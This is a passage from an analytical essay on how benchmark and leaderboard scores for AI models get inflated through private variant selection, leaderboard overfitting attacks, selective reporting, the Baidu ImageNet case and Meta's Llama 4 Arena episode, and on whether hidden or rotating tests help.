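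Research papers sometimes disclose the selection. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) compares ways of training language models to reason. For most methods, it reports the model after 200 training updates. For two of them, it reports checkpoints selected by their scores on the same 150 questions used for the final comparison. Those two methods may have a small unfair advantage, but the disclosure lets readers allow for it.

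Less is known about the variants behind leaderboard entries. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, write that neither the number of privately tested variants nor their similarity is public. The only documented count they use is 27, the number of Llama 4 versions that Meta tested before a release. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that the list was fixed before they saw any benchmark results. A count alone would not be enough, because a developer can build later candidates in response to the scores of earlier ones.

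### The best of 100 equal models

Consider again a developer who has 100 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the one with the highest score. Part of the luck in the variants' scores is shared. If the test happens to contain easy questions, every variant benefits, and picking the highest score gains nothing from that. The developer gains only from the luck that differs between variants. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two variants' scores, the winner's score is too high on average by about

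$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy, $n$ is the number of questions and $c_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

With independent errors, the inflation is again about 4.5 points on 500 questions and 0.45 points on 50,000. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 points and 0.2 points. Test size matters much more than the number of variants. Having a hundredth as many questions makes the inflation ten times as large, while going from 100 variants to 1,000 makes it only 29% larger.

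Real variants differ in quality, so the winner ranks first partly because it is better. The inflation from a single round is therefore usually smaller than this, but it can accumulate over many rounds.

If a company tests 100 equally good variants of a model and releases the one that scores highest, the released model is no worse than the others, but its inflated score can mislead people who compare it with a rival's. If the rival also reported the best of 100 similar variants, both scores are inflated equally and the comparison is fair. If the rival tested only ten, the first company gains a lead of about 0.8 points on a 500-question benchmark, even when the variants' errors are correlated at 0.8.

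An experiment with small language models supports this kind of calculation. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and software selected among them by their scores on the same small set of questions. The experiment measured true accuracy on separate questions. When the reused set had between 8 and 256 questions, the share of the apparent gain that was real was close to what a simple model of chance predicts.

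### How small current benchmarks are

The nine tests in version 5.0.1 of a widely used index of model ability have between 40 and 3,000 tasks each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table compares them with SWE-bench Verified and ImageNet's validation set. The last two columns apply the formula to a pass/fail test of each size, assuming 100 model variants that are all 80% accurate.

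| Test | Tasks or questions | Gain if errors are independent | Gain if errors correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (science) | 40 | 15.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 66 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (business projects) | 91 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
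| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (knowledge) | 3,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These figures illustrate the effect of test size and don't estimate how inflated the published scores are. Some of the tests give partial credit or compare models in pairs. The formula also overstates the gain by a point or two on the smallest tests, where a model scoring 80% has few questions left to gain. Artificial Analysis runs several of these tests three or five times, which reduces the effect of luck in a model's attempts but not in the selection of tasks.

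Artificial Analysis also runs larger tests outside the index, including HealthBench, with 5,000 conversations, and a multilingual version of MMLU, with about 6,000 questions. Even these two are only about a tenth the size of ImageNet's validation set.

Combining tests reduces random error less than the total number of tasks suggests. The index has 5,156 tasks, but 3,000 of them belong to a test that counts for 15% of the result, the same weight as the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. If every task were pass/fail and equally hard, the index would have about as much random error as a single test of 840 questions. Yang and Chen found the same problem in an average of GSM8K and MMLU scores for one family of models, where GSM8K supplied 9% of the questions but 91% of the random variation.

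#### Luck at the top of public leaderboards

Even without private testing, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be inflated by luck, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors models that got lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on that sample, and measured how much higher the top model scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled this difference to the benchmark's full size.

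On SWE-bench Verified, the top two of 173 entries were tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. By their criteria, 13 entries were too close to separate from the leaders. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point on seven.

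Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The top score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. Their rule for choosing a test size implies that reducing the inflation on SWE-bench Verified from 0.9 points to 0.1 would take about 40,000 tasks, nearly as many as the images in ImageNet's validation set.

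This estimate covers only luck among the published entries. If a company submitted the best of many private variants, its score would be inflated further, and the extra inflation could easily match the typical margin of a new record. Many close rankings are unreliable even without this effect. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support, before any correction for hidden variants.

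### How alike a company's variants are

The calculations above depend heavily on the correlation between variants, which outsiders can measure only for public models. Yang and Chen found that the average correlation in overall scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across 12 families of related models, with a median of 0.71, and was about 0.50 between models from different developers. At a correlation of 0.71, the best of 100 equal variants would gain about 2.4 points on 500 questions.

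Yang and Chen also trained their own variants of several open models. In most of these families, the typical correlation between variants was only 0.42 to 0.58. Variants trained on people's preferences between answers were more alike, at 0.81, because this training changed the models very little. The correlation also depends on whether one imagines drawing new questions or new MMLU subjects. In one family, it was 0.46 for new questions and 0.92 for new subjects.

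For comparison, the 85% agreement that Mania and colleagues measured among ImageNet models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, so related language models seem to share their mistakes about as much as image models did. This similarity may well still offer some protection when a benchmark is reused, but the error it reduces is much larger on a test of 100 tasks.

### A leaderboard with many ways to win

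Frontier developers usually track many scores at once, such as those for coding, mathematics and safety. The Ladder protects a test by releasing a score only when somebody clearly beats the record. Allouah and Duchi studied how this protection changes when there are many kinds of record to beat.

In their setting, a benchmark scores every model on several criteria, and users can combine the criteria with any weights they like. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user asks for the best score so far under some weighting. The leaderboard reports only that score. Both people can use earlier answers to decide what to do next. Allouah and Duchi ask how large the test must be for every reported score to be close to its true value, with high probability. For $k$ submissions and $d$ criteria, the required size is of the order of

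$$\begin{cases}\log k & \text{if } d \text{ is fixed}\\[2pt] \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k\end{cases}$$

Between the $\log k$ and $\sqrt{k}$ rates, the required test set size grows roughly exponentially with the number of criteria. As the number of submissions $k$ increases from 10,000 to a million, $\log k$ grows by half, while $\sqrt{k}$ becomes ten times as large. Accurately answering $k$ arbitrary questions about the test data, each chosen in response to earlier answers, also requires a test set that grows as $\sqrt{k}$. So with enough criteria, reporting only the best score no longer saves any data, up to a constant factor. The same rate applies even if the leaderboard only names an approximately best model and gives no score.

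A simple example shows why extra criteria reveal so much. Suppose developers submit three models in this order:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | New record on the average? | New record on task 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% | – | – |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% | No | Yes |

A leaderboard that ranks models only by their average score reveals nothing new about the third model. If users can also rank by task 2 alone, the third model sets a record and the leaderboard releases its score. Allouah and Duchi define "frontier capacity" as the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each sets a clear record under some weighting of the criteria. They prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

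Every released score includes some luck on the test questions. A developer who makes each submission win under a different weighting can learn how lucky each one was, then combine the lucky ones, as in the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard.

#### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a leaderboard that releases as little information as this setting allows, apart from some smaller factors. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a list of score profiles, each consisting of one model's scores on all the criteria. For every new model, it

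1. finds the weighting under which the model would improve most on the list;
2. adds random noise to that improvement and checks whether the result is large enough;
3. if it is, adds a noisy copy of the model's profile to the list;
4. answers the user's request from the list alone.

The first step has to cover every weighting, because a model that is no improvement under one weighting may be the best under a later one. With a few criteria, the list stays short and the required test size grows only with $\log k$, but with many criteria, no design can avoid growth at the $\sqrt{k}$ rate.

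An organiser can avoid most of this penalty by letting users rank models by only one criterion at a time. The $\sqrt{k}$ rate then applies only once there are about as many criteria as submissions. But people who need a model that is good at several things would lose the ranking they care about.

#### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether the problem could arise on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked four benchmarks using stored results from existing models. They divided each benchmark's questions into a small part for planning the attack, a part that the leaderboard reused, and a held-out part. They then chose two models that tended to fail on different questions and built thousands of "routers" that randomly assigned each question to one of the two models.

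They submitted the same routers to two leaderboards. One released a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The other released a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attacker kept the routers that had done well and combined them by majority vote into a final router. This router was a "false winner" if it ranked above every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

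| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap, several criteria | Score gap, overall score only | False winners, several criteria | False winners, overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
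| Average | | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile over 250 trials, so most trials had smaller gaps. The false winners are more striking because, with feedback on several criteria, the final router almost always ranked first on the reused questions but never on the held-out ones.

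On HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard with several criteria released scores for about 1,000 of the nearly 33,000 random routers, while the one with only an overall score released scores for about two. Requiring improvements to exceed a margin of half a point before releasing scores helped, but 66.8% of trials still produced a false winner with several criteria, compared with 8.4% with only the overall score. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also started to hide real improvements.

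These were deliberate attacks. They used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, and they combined two models by tossing coins, which no ordinary developer would do. Allouah and Duchi say that ordinary model development may never run into this vulnerability. They write that finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persisted on fresh questions.

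The theorem leaves the constant in front of $\log k$ unspecified, so we cannot tell whether a suite like Olmo 3's 43 tasks is large enough to cause trouble. But it does weaken one reason for optimism. A company that sees all its own scores lacks the Ladder's protection, and it can no longer rely on the habit of responding only to new records if there are dozens of records to beat.

### Reasons to expect less harm

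A few companies may still run fewer tests in total than the many researchers who used the older image benchmarks. Thousands of papers report results on CIFAR-10, and many of the researchers must have tried several models for each one they published. Large training runs are expensive, so a frontier developer can afford only a few, although checkpoints and small changes to post-training cost much less. We have no totals for either group, but the exact numbers may not matter much, because going from 1,000 equally good variants to 10,000 increases the inflation of the best score by only about a fifth.

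Frontier benchmarks also don't last long. Researchers reused CIFAR-10 for about a decade, but the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. On its 731 public tasks, picking the best of 100 equally capable model variants with errors correlated at 0.8 would add about 1.7 points. This selection could easily decide which of two closely scoring models ranks first, but it explains very little of the 57-point rise.

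Mania and colleagues argue that overfitting can become harder as researchers explore better models, because those models are also more alike. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are probably very similar, so testing 100 of them may cause no more overfitting than testing a few independent models.

The AI research agents that Bertran and colleagues studied also tuned their models repeatedly against the same validation data, with little sign of overfitting. This is the closest available experiment to one developer testing repeatedly in private. But their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, about 38 times the number of tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, so the result is weak evidence about tuning on the smallest current benchmarks.

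A company can also use private tests to check its public scores, and it has good reason to, because building its next model on a method that only looked good by luck would waste money. If a new variant improves on a public benchmark but not on a fresh private test of the same skill, staff can discard the variant or at least distrust the gain. This works only while they use the private test sparingly, because choosing between variants by their private scores would gradually inflate those scores too. The check also helps the company make decisions more than it helps the public, who may still see only the higher score.

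## Commercial pressure and selective reporting

A company may publish a benchmark score even after its private tests show that the score is too high, because customers and investors compare models by such numbers. But companies also competed over ImageNet. In early 2015, three of them were trying to beat the human error rate, which AIwire (2015) gives as 5.1%. Microsoft reached 4.94% on February 6, Google 4.8% five days later, and Baidu 4.58% on May 11. Recht and colleagues later found that most of the measured progress on ImageNet was real, so commercial competition alone does not necessarily make a benchmark unreliable.

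### Baidu's 200 submissions

Baidu's result came from the official ImageNet test server, which kept the answers secret and accepted two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported in a public statement that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit allowed about 48 submissions in that period.

The organisers said the extra submissions gave the team an advantage because it could pick the best of many similar models and use the test results to decide what to research next. On a test of 100,000 images, picking the best model would have lowered the error rate by less than 0.2 points, even if all 200 submissions had been equally good and made independent mistakes. That gain is small, but Baidu's lead over Google was only 0.22 points.

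Ren Wu, the lead author of Baidu's paper, first argued that the submission limit applied separately to each of the paper's five authors, according to dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. His reading would have allowed about 240 submissions in total, but the team would still have broken the limit by making more than 40 in five days in March. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that Baidu's own review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that the company fired Wu.

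The organisers could catch the team because every submission went through their server. They noticed the problem on May 14 and eight days later asked Baidu to stay out of the competition for 12 months. However, their submission limit did not cover the public validation images used for most published results, so any lab could privately test 200 models on those without breaking a rule. Enforcement therefore probably explains little of the mild record on ImageNet.

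### What the image studies could not measure

Commercial pressure can lead a company to tune its models more heavily against a test, leave out weaker results, and run the test under favourable conditions, such as with special instructions or a version of the model that customers will not get.

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies measured only the effects of tuning. Recht and colleagues themselves ran every model on the same sets of old and new images, so no company could choose which results to show or how to run the test. Their findings therefore don't show how much selective publication or favourable set-ups can raise a model's reported score.

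### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$, chosen so that the votes fit

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

and converts the strengths to a points scale. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

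*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. (This is not the Singh who wrote *LeakScale*.) The public data leave out unreleased models, so the researchers collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 of these models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

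A developer could see the score of each private variant and then publish only the best. The study identified developers by asking models who made them, which is an imperfect method, and its authors disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, does not deny that private testing took place. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its published policy had allowed private testing since March 2024 and that any developer could do it, subject to capacity.

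#### How many points private testing adds

Estimates of the gain differ widely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives an estimate from outside the dispute, based on 4,676 Arena contests.

| Source of estimate | Private variants | Gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of simulation | 10 | About 100 points |
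| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 points |
| *Hidden Measurement Error* | 27 | 32 to 56 points |
| LMArena | 50 | About 11 points, after 3,000 votes |

The two figures from Singh and colleagues conflict. LMArena also objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in their simulation, and that spread determines the gain. A developer deserves part of the gain if its top variant really is better. The estimate in *Hidden Measurement Error* probably overstates the effect on the live leaderboard, where a typical model has more votes at launch than in the paper's sample.

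A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points through luck.

Even a gain of this size can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the identical copies' scores differ by no more than chance would produce, but a developer with many private variants can benefit from such chance differences.

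#### Unequal access to voters' requests

Developers that run their own models for the Arena see every request visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests. For the start-up Reka, the highest share was 3.3%.

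LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of contests, not the 8.8% it attributes to the study. Most of this disagreement comes from definitions, since the study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that large companies tend to have several of them.

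This data can help a developer prepare, because visitors repeat requests. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the Arena, and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

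| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins more than doubled, but LMArena rightly points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but this is weak evidence because learning to answer better in conversation might not improve a model's MMLU score. The experiment looks more like training on the test task than like memorisation, and some of the improvement may be useful to people who ask similar questions.

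### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with an Arena score of 1,417. Its launch text, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed that score to "an experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

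The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They then tested the public version. AINews reports that it scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. The Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one "experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

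None of the usual protections against overfitting would have exposed this favourable set-up. Voters preferred the experimental version, so thousands of fresh votes would have confirmed its score. The score was misleading because Meta released a different model.

### What Arena has changed since

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also labels scores based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

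Fresh votes reduce the luck in a score only gradually if the old votes still count. In the earlier example, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000 would leave about eight of the 13 points due to luck.

Arena has adopted fewer of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for:

| What Singh and colleagues wanted | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a variant |
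| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Choose contests that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena has continued to change its rules. The April 30 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose the standing instructions for its public model, but the current version omits that permission. Neither version requires developers to disclose how many private variants they tested, so outsiders still lack the records that Yang and Chen called for.

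Arena also has a financial interest that the ImageNet organisers did not have when they excluded Baidu. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. Its customers include AI developers, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), a report on the funding round that valued Arena at $3.1 billion. Arena now depends partly on money from companies whose models it ranks, though this is not evidence that payments affect the rankings.

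### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Selective reporting can mislead even when every score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks and each wins ten. If each company announces only its model's ten wins, both can truthfully claim to lead on every benchmark they report.

Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 release announcements during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers could therefore rarely compare new models from announcements alone.

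Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. A developer may know better than outsiders what its customers need, but it can also design a test around its model's strengths.

Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Other developers called it a test of reasoning or of "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers also seemed willing to keep citing a benchmark after its quality had been questioned. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. More than 60% of the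 announcements that mentioned the exam came after that estimate.

These figures show that announcements are hard to compare, but not that companies hid bad results. A benchmark may appear only once because it was new, or because it tests something that few models do, such as generating video. To measure selective reporting, Baack and colleagues would have needed the developers' unpublished scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Two of the models it covers had no published score on GPQA Diamond, the most widely used version of GPQA, and outsiders could not tell whether the developers had never run the test or had kept the result private.

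Two companies that report the same benchmark may have run it differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes choices at every stage that can change the result, including the wording of the instructions. A company can try several reasonable set-ups and report the best one. The gain can be large, as the SWE-agent researchers showed by changing only the harness.

### Readers who distrust the rankings

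Exaggerated scores do less harm if the people choosing models discount them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and most tried models on their own tasks. Seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks. All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes, partly because these use real users' requests, although five recognised that people can manipulate the votes.

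Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight researchers in their study distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide to which models to try. That conclusion seems too strong, because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. All eight were also graduate students or postdocs, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts, so their habits may be weak evidence of how companies choose models.

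Even sceptical readers can keep the pressure on developers. The three participants who study language processing said reviewers expect them to compare their methods with the top-scoring models. A ranking used only to make a shortlist also matters commercially, because people are unlikely to try a model that isn't on it.

### What customers and rivals can catch

These checks worked well in the Llama 4 episode. Users noticed within days that the public model behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operators could retest the public model because anyone could download it. Meta gained a few days of good publicity and then had to answer accusations of cheating.

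Small exaggerations are much harder to notice. A model with an 11-point lead on the Arena wins about 51.6% of votes against its rival, and a customer would need nearly 4,000 side-by-side comparisons to distinguish that from a tie. Customers who try a model themselves can therefore discover that it is much worse than advertised, but not that its company won a close race through luck or a slightly better set-up. They can still learn whether the model does their own work well enough, which is often what they most need to know.

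Rivals have the money and motive to rerun a developer's tests, and they can expose a favourable set-up if the developer describes it or releases the model. However, they cannot test variants that the developer never released, and they have reason to choose tests on which the developer's models look weak. Running every released model on the same benchmarks under the same conditions would deal with selective publication and favourable set-ups, but tuning and leaked answers could still inflate scores.

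## Whether hidden tests, rotation and outside evaluators restore the old conditions

The three main ways to protect a benchmark are to hide the questions, to replace them regularly, and to have an independent organisation run the test and publish the results, but none of these solves every problem.

| | Copied answers | Tuning to repeated scores | Training on similar tasks | Favourable set-ups and selective reporting |
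|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Prevents most copying | Slows it | No effect | No effect |
| Regular replacement | Prevents copying until the new questions spread | Makes developers start again | Little effect unless the type of task changes | No effect |
| Outside evaluators | No effect by themselves | Can limit the number of attempts | No effect | Prevents most of it for released models |

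### Hidden questions

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of abstract puzzles that people find fairly easy. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, publishes some of the tasks and withholds two other sets, a "semi-private" one for testing commercial models and a private one for competitions.

The semi-private set is less secure than the private set because ARC Prize has to send its tasks to the developers' servers. Developers must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that "limited leakage" is possible. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley and colleagues point out that such agreements require a lot of trust, because the developer must not change its policy and everyone who handles the data must follow it without error. Very few people have access to the private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls "theoretically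 free from leakage".

ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. It verifies an outside team's submission only if the two scores differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. These wide limits allow for differences in difficulty between the sets, but a score inflated by several points would also pass. Kaggle avoids such differences in difficulty by splitting its test data at random.

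Hiding the questions doesn't stop developers from tuning their models to a test, because they still learn from their scores. Allouah and Duchi's attacks on language-model benchmarks needed only the scores that a leaderboard released. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, but its policy doesn't limit the number of runs.

Hiding the questions doesn't stop developers from preparing models for them either, because public examples show what the hidden tasks look like. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also included rules that appeared only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests.

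### A hidden test that one developer owns

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them not public. Epoch AI produced the benchmark and OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see most of the solutions. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about this arrangement, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it publicly.

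According to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the problems. That promise does not cover testing. OpenAI has run its own FrontierMath evaluations, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says Epoch had no part in them.

To check for overfitting, Epoch withholds some of the material from OpenAI. In Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, OpenAI could see all 290 problems but only 237 solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it could see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare two earlier OpenAI models on the two groups of problems:

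| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting" and says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. But these checks could easily miss a large effect. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is consistent with anything from no inflation to 25 points of inflation.

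In Tier 4, both models did much better on the withheld problems. A gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the withheld problems may be easier. If they are, scores on the other problems could be somewhat inflated without the comparison showing it.

Epoch could separate the two explanations by testing models from other companies, which have not had access to any of the problems. If those models also score higher on the withheld problems by a similar amount, the gap comes from difficulty. If their gap is smaller than that of OpenAI's models, OpenAI's access probably did not help its scores. A larger gap would suggest that it did.

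Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Only 12 of the 338 that remain are public.

### Why private benchmarks also saturate

If hidden tests worked, we might expect them to stay useful for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no meaningful difference between 56 public benchmarks and four private ones. For each benchmark, it calculated a saturation index from the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$:

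$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to separate. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

This does not show that hiding a test is useless, because real progress would produce the same pattern. If the five best models can all truly solve 95% of the questions, the test will saturate whether or not it is hidden. According to the study, saturation can reflect mastery of a task. Contamination can even lower the index, because if only one model has memorised a public test, its lead makes the test look less saturated.

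Four private benchmarks are also too few for a useful comparison. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

The index also depends heavily on how the study estimates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85% on 400 questions. The study's method treats this as a test of 20 questions and gives an index of 0.80, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions, the index would be 0.01. Using the full number keeps the benchmarks in a similar order, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation category.

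The study's evidence on test size is more useful. Larger tests were less saturated even after the researchers accounted for other properties, which fits the earlier finding that many current benchmarks are too small to distinguish between models that perform similarly.

A better way to measure the effect of hiding test questions would be to split one benchmark at random, publish half and compare each model's scores on the two halves. According to Sculley and colleagues, the FACTS Grounding benchmark already publishes half of its test set, partly so that people can look for models that trained on that half.

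### Replacing the questions

A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended. Sculley and colleagues describe how LiveBench adds new questions every week from sources such as recent news and scientific papers, and keeps the newest ones private. LiveBench can then release the older questions for outsiders to check. But a recent article may already be in a model's training data, and many subjects have no regular supply of new material.

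Unsolved problems provide stronger protection because there is no known answer to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

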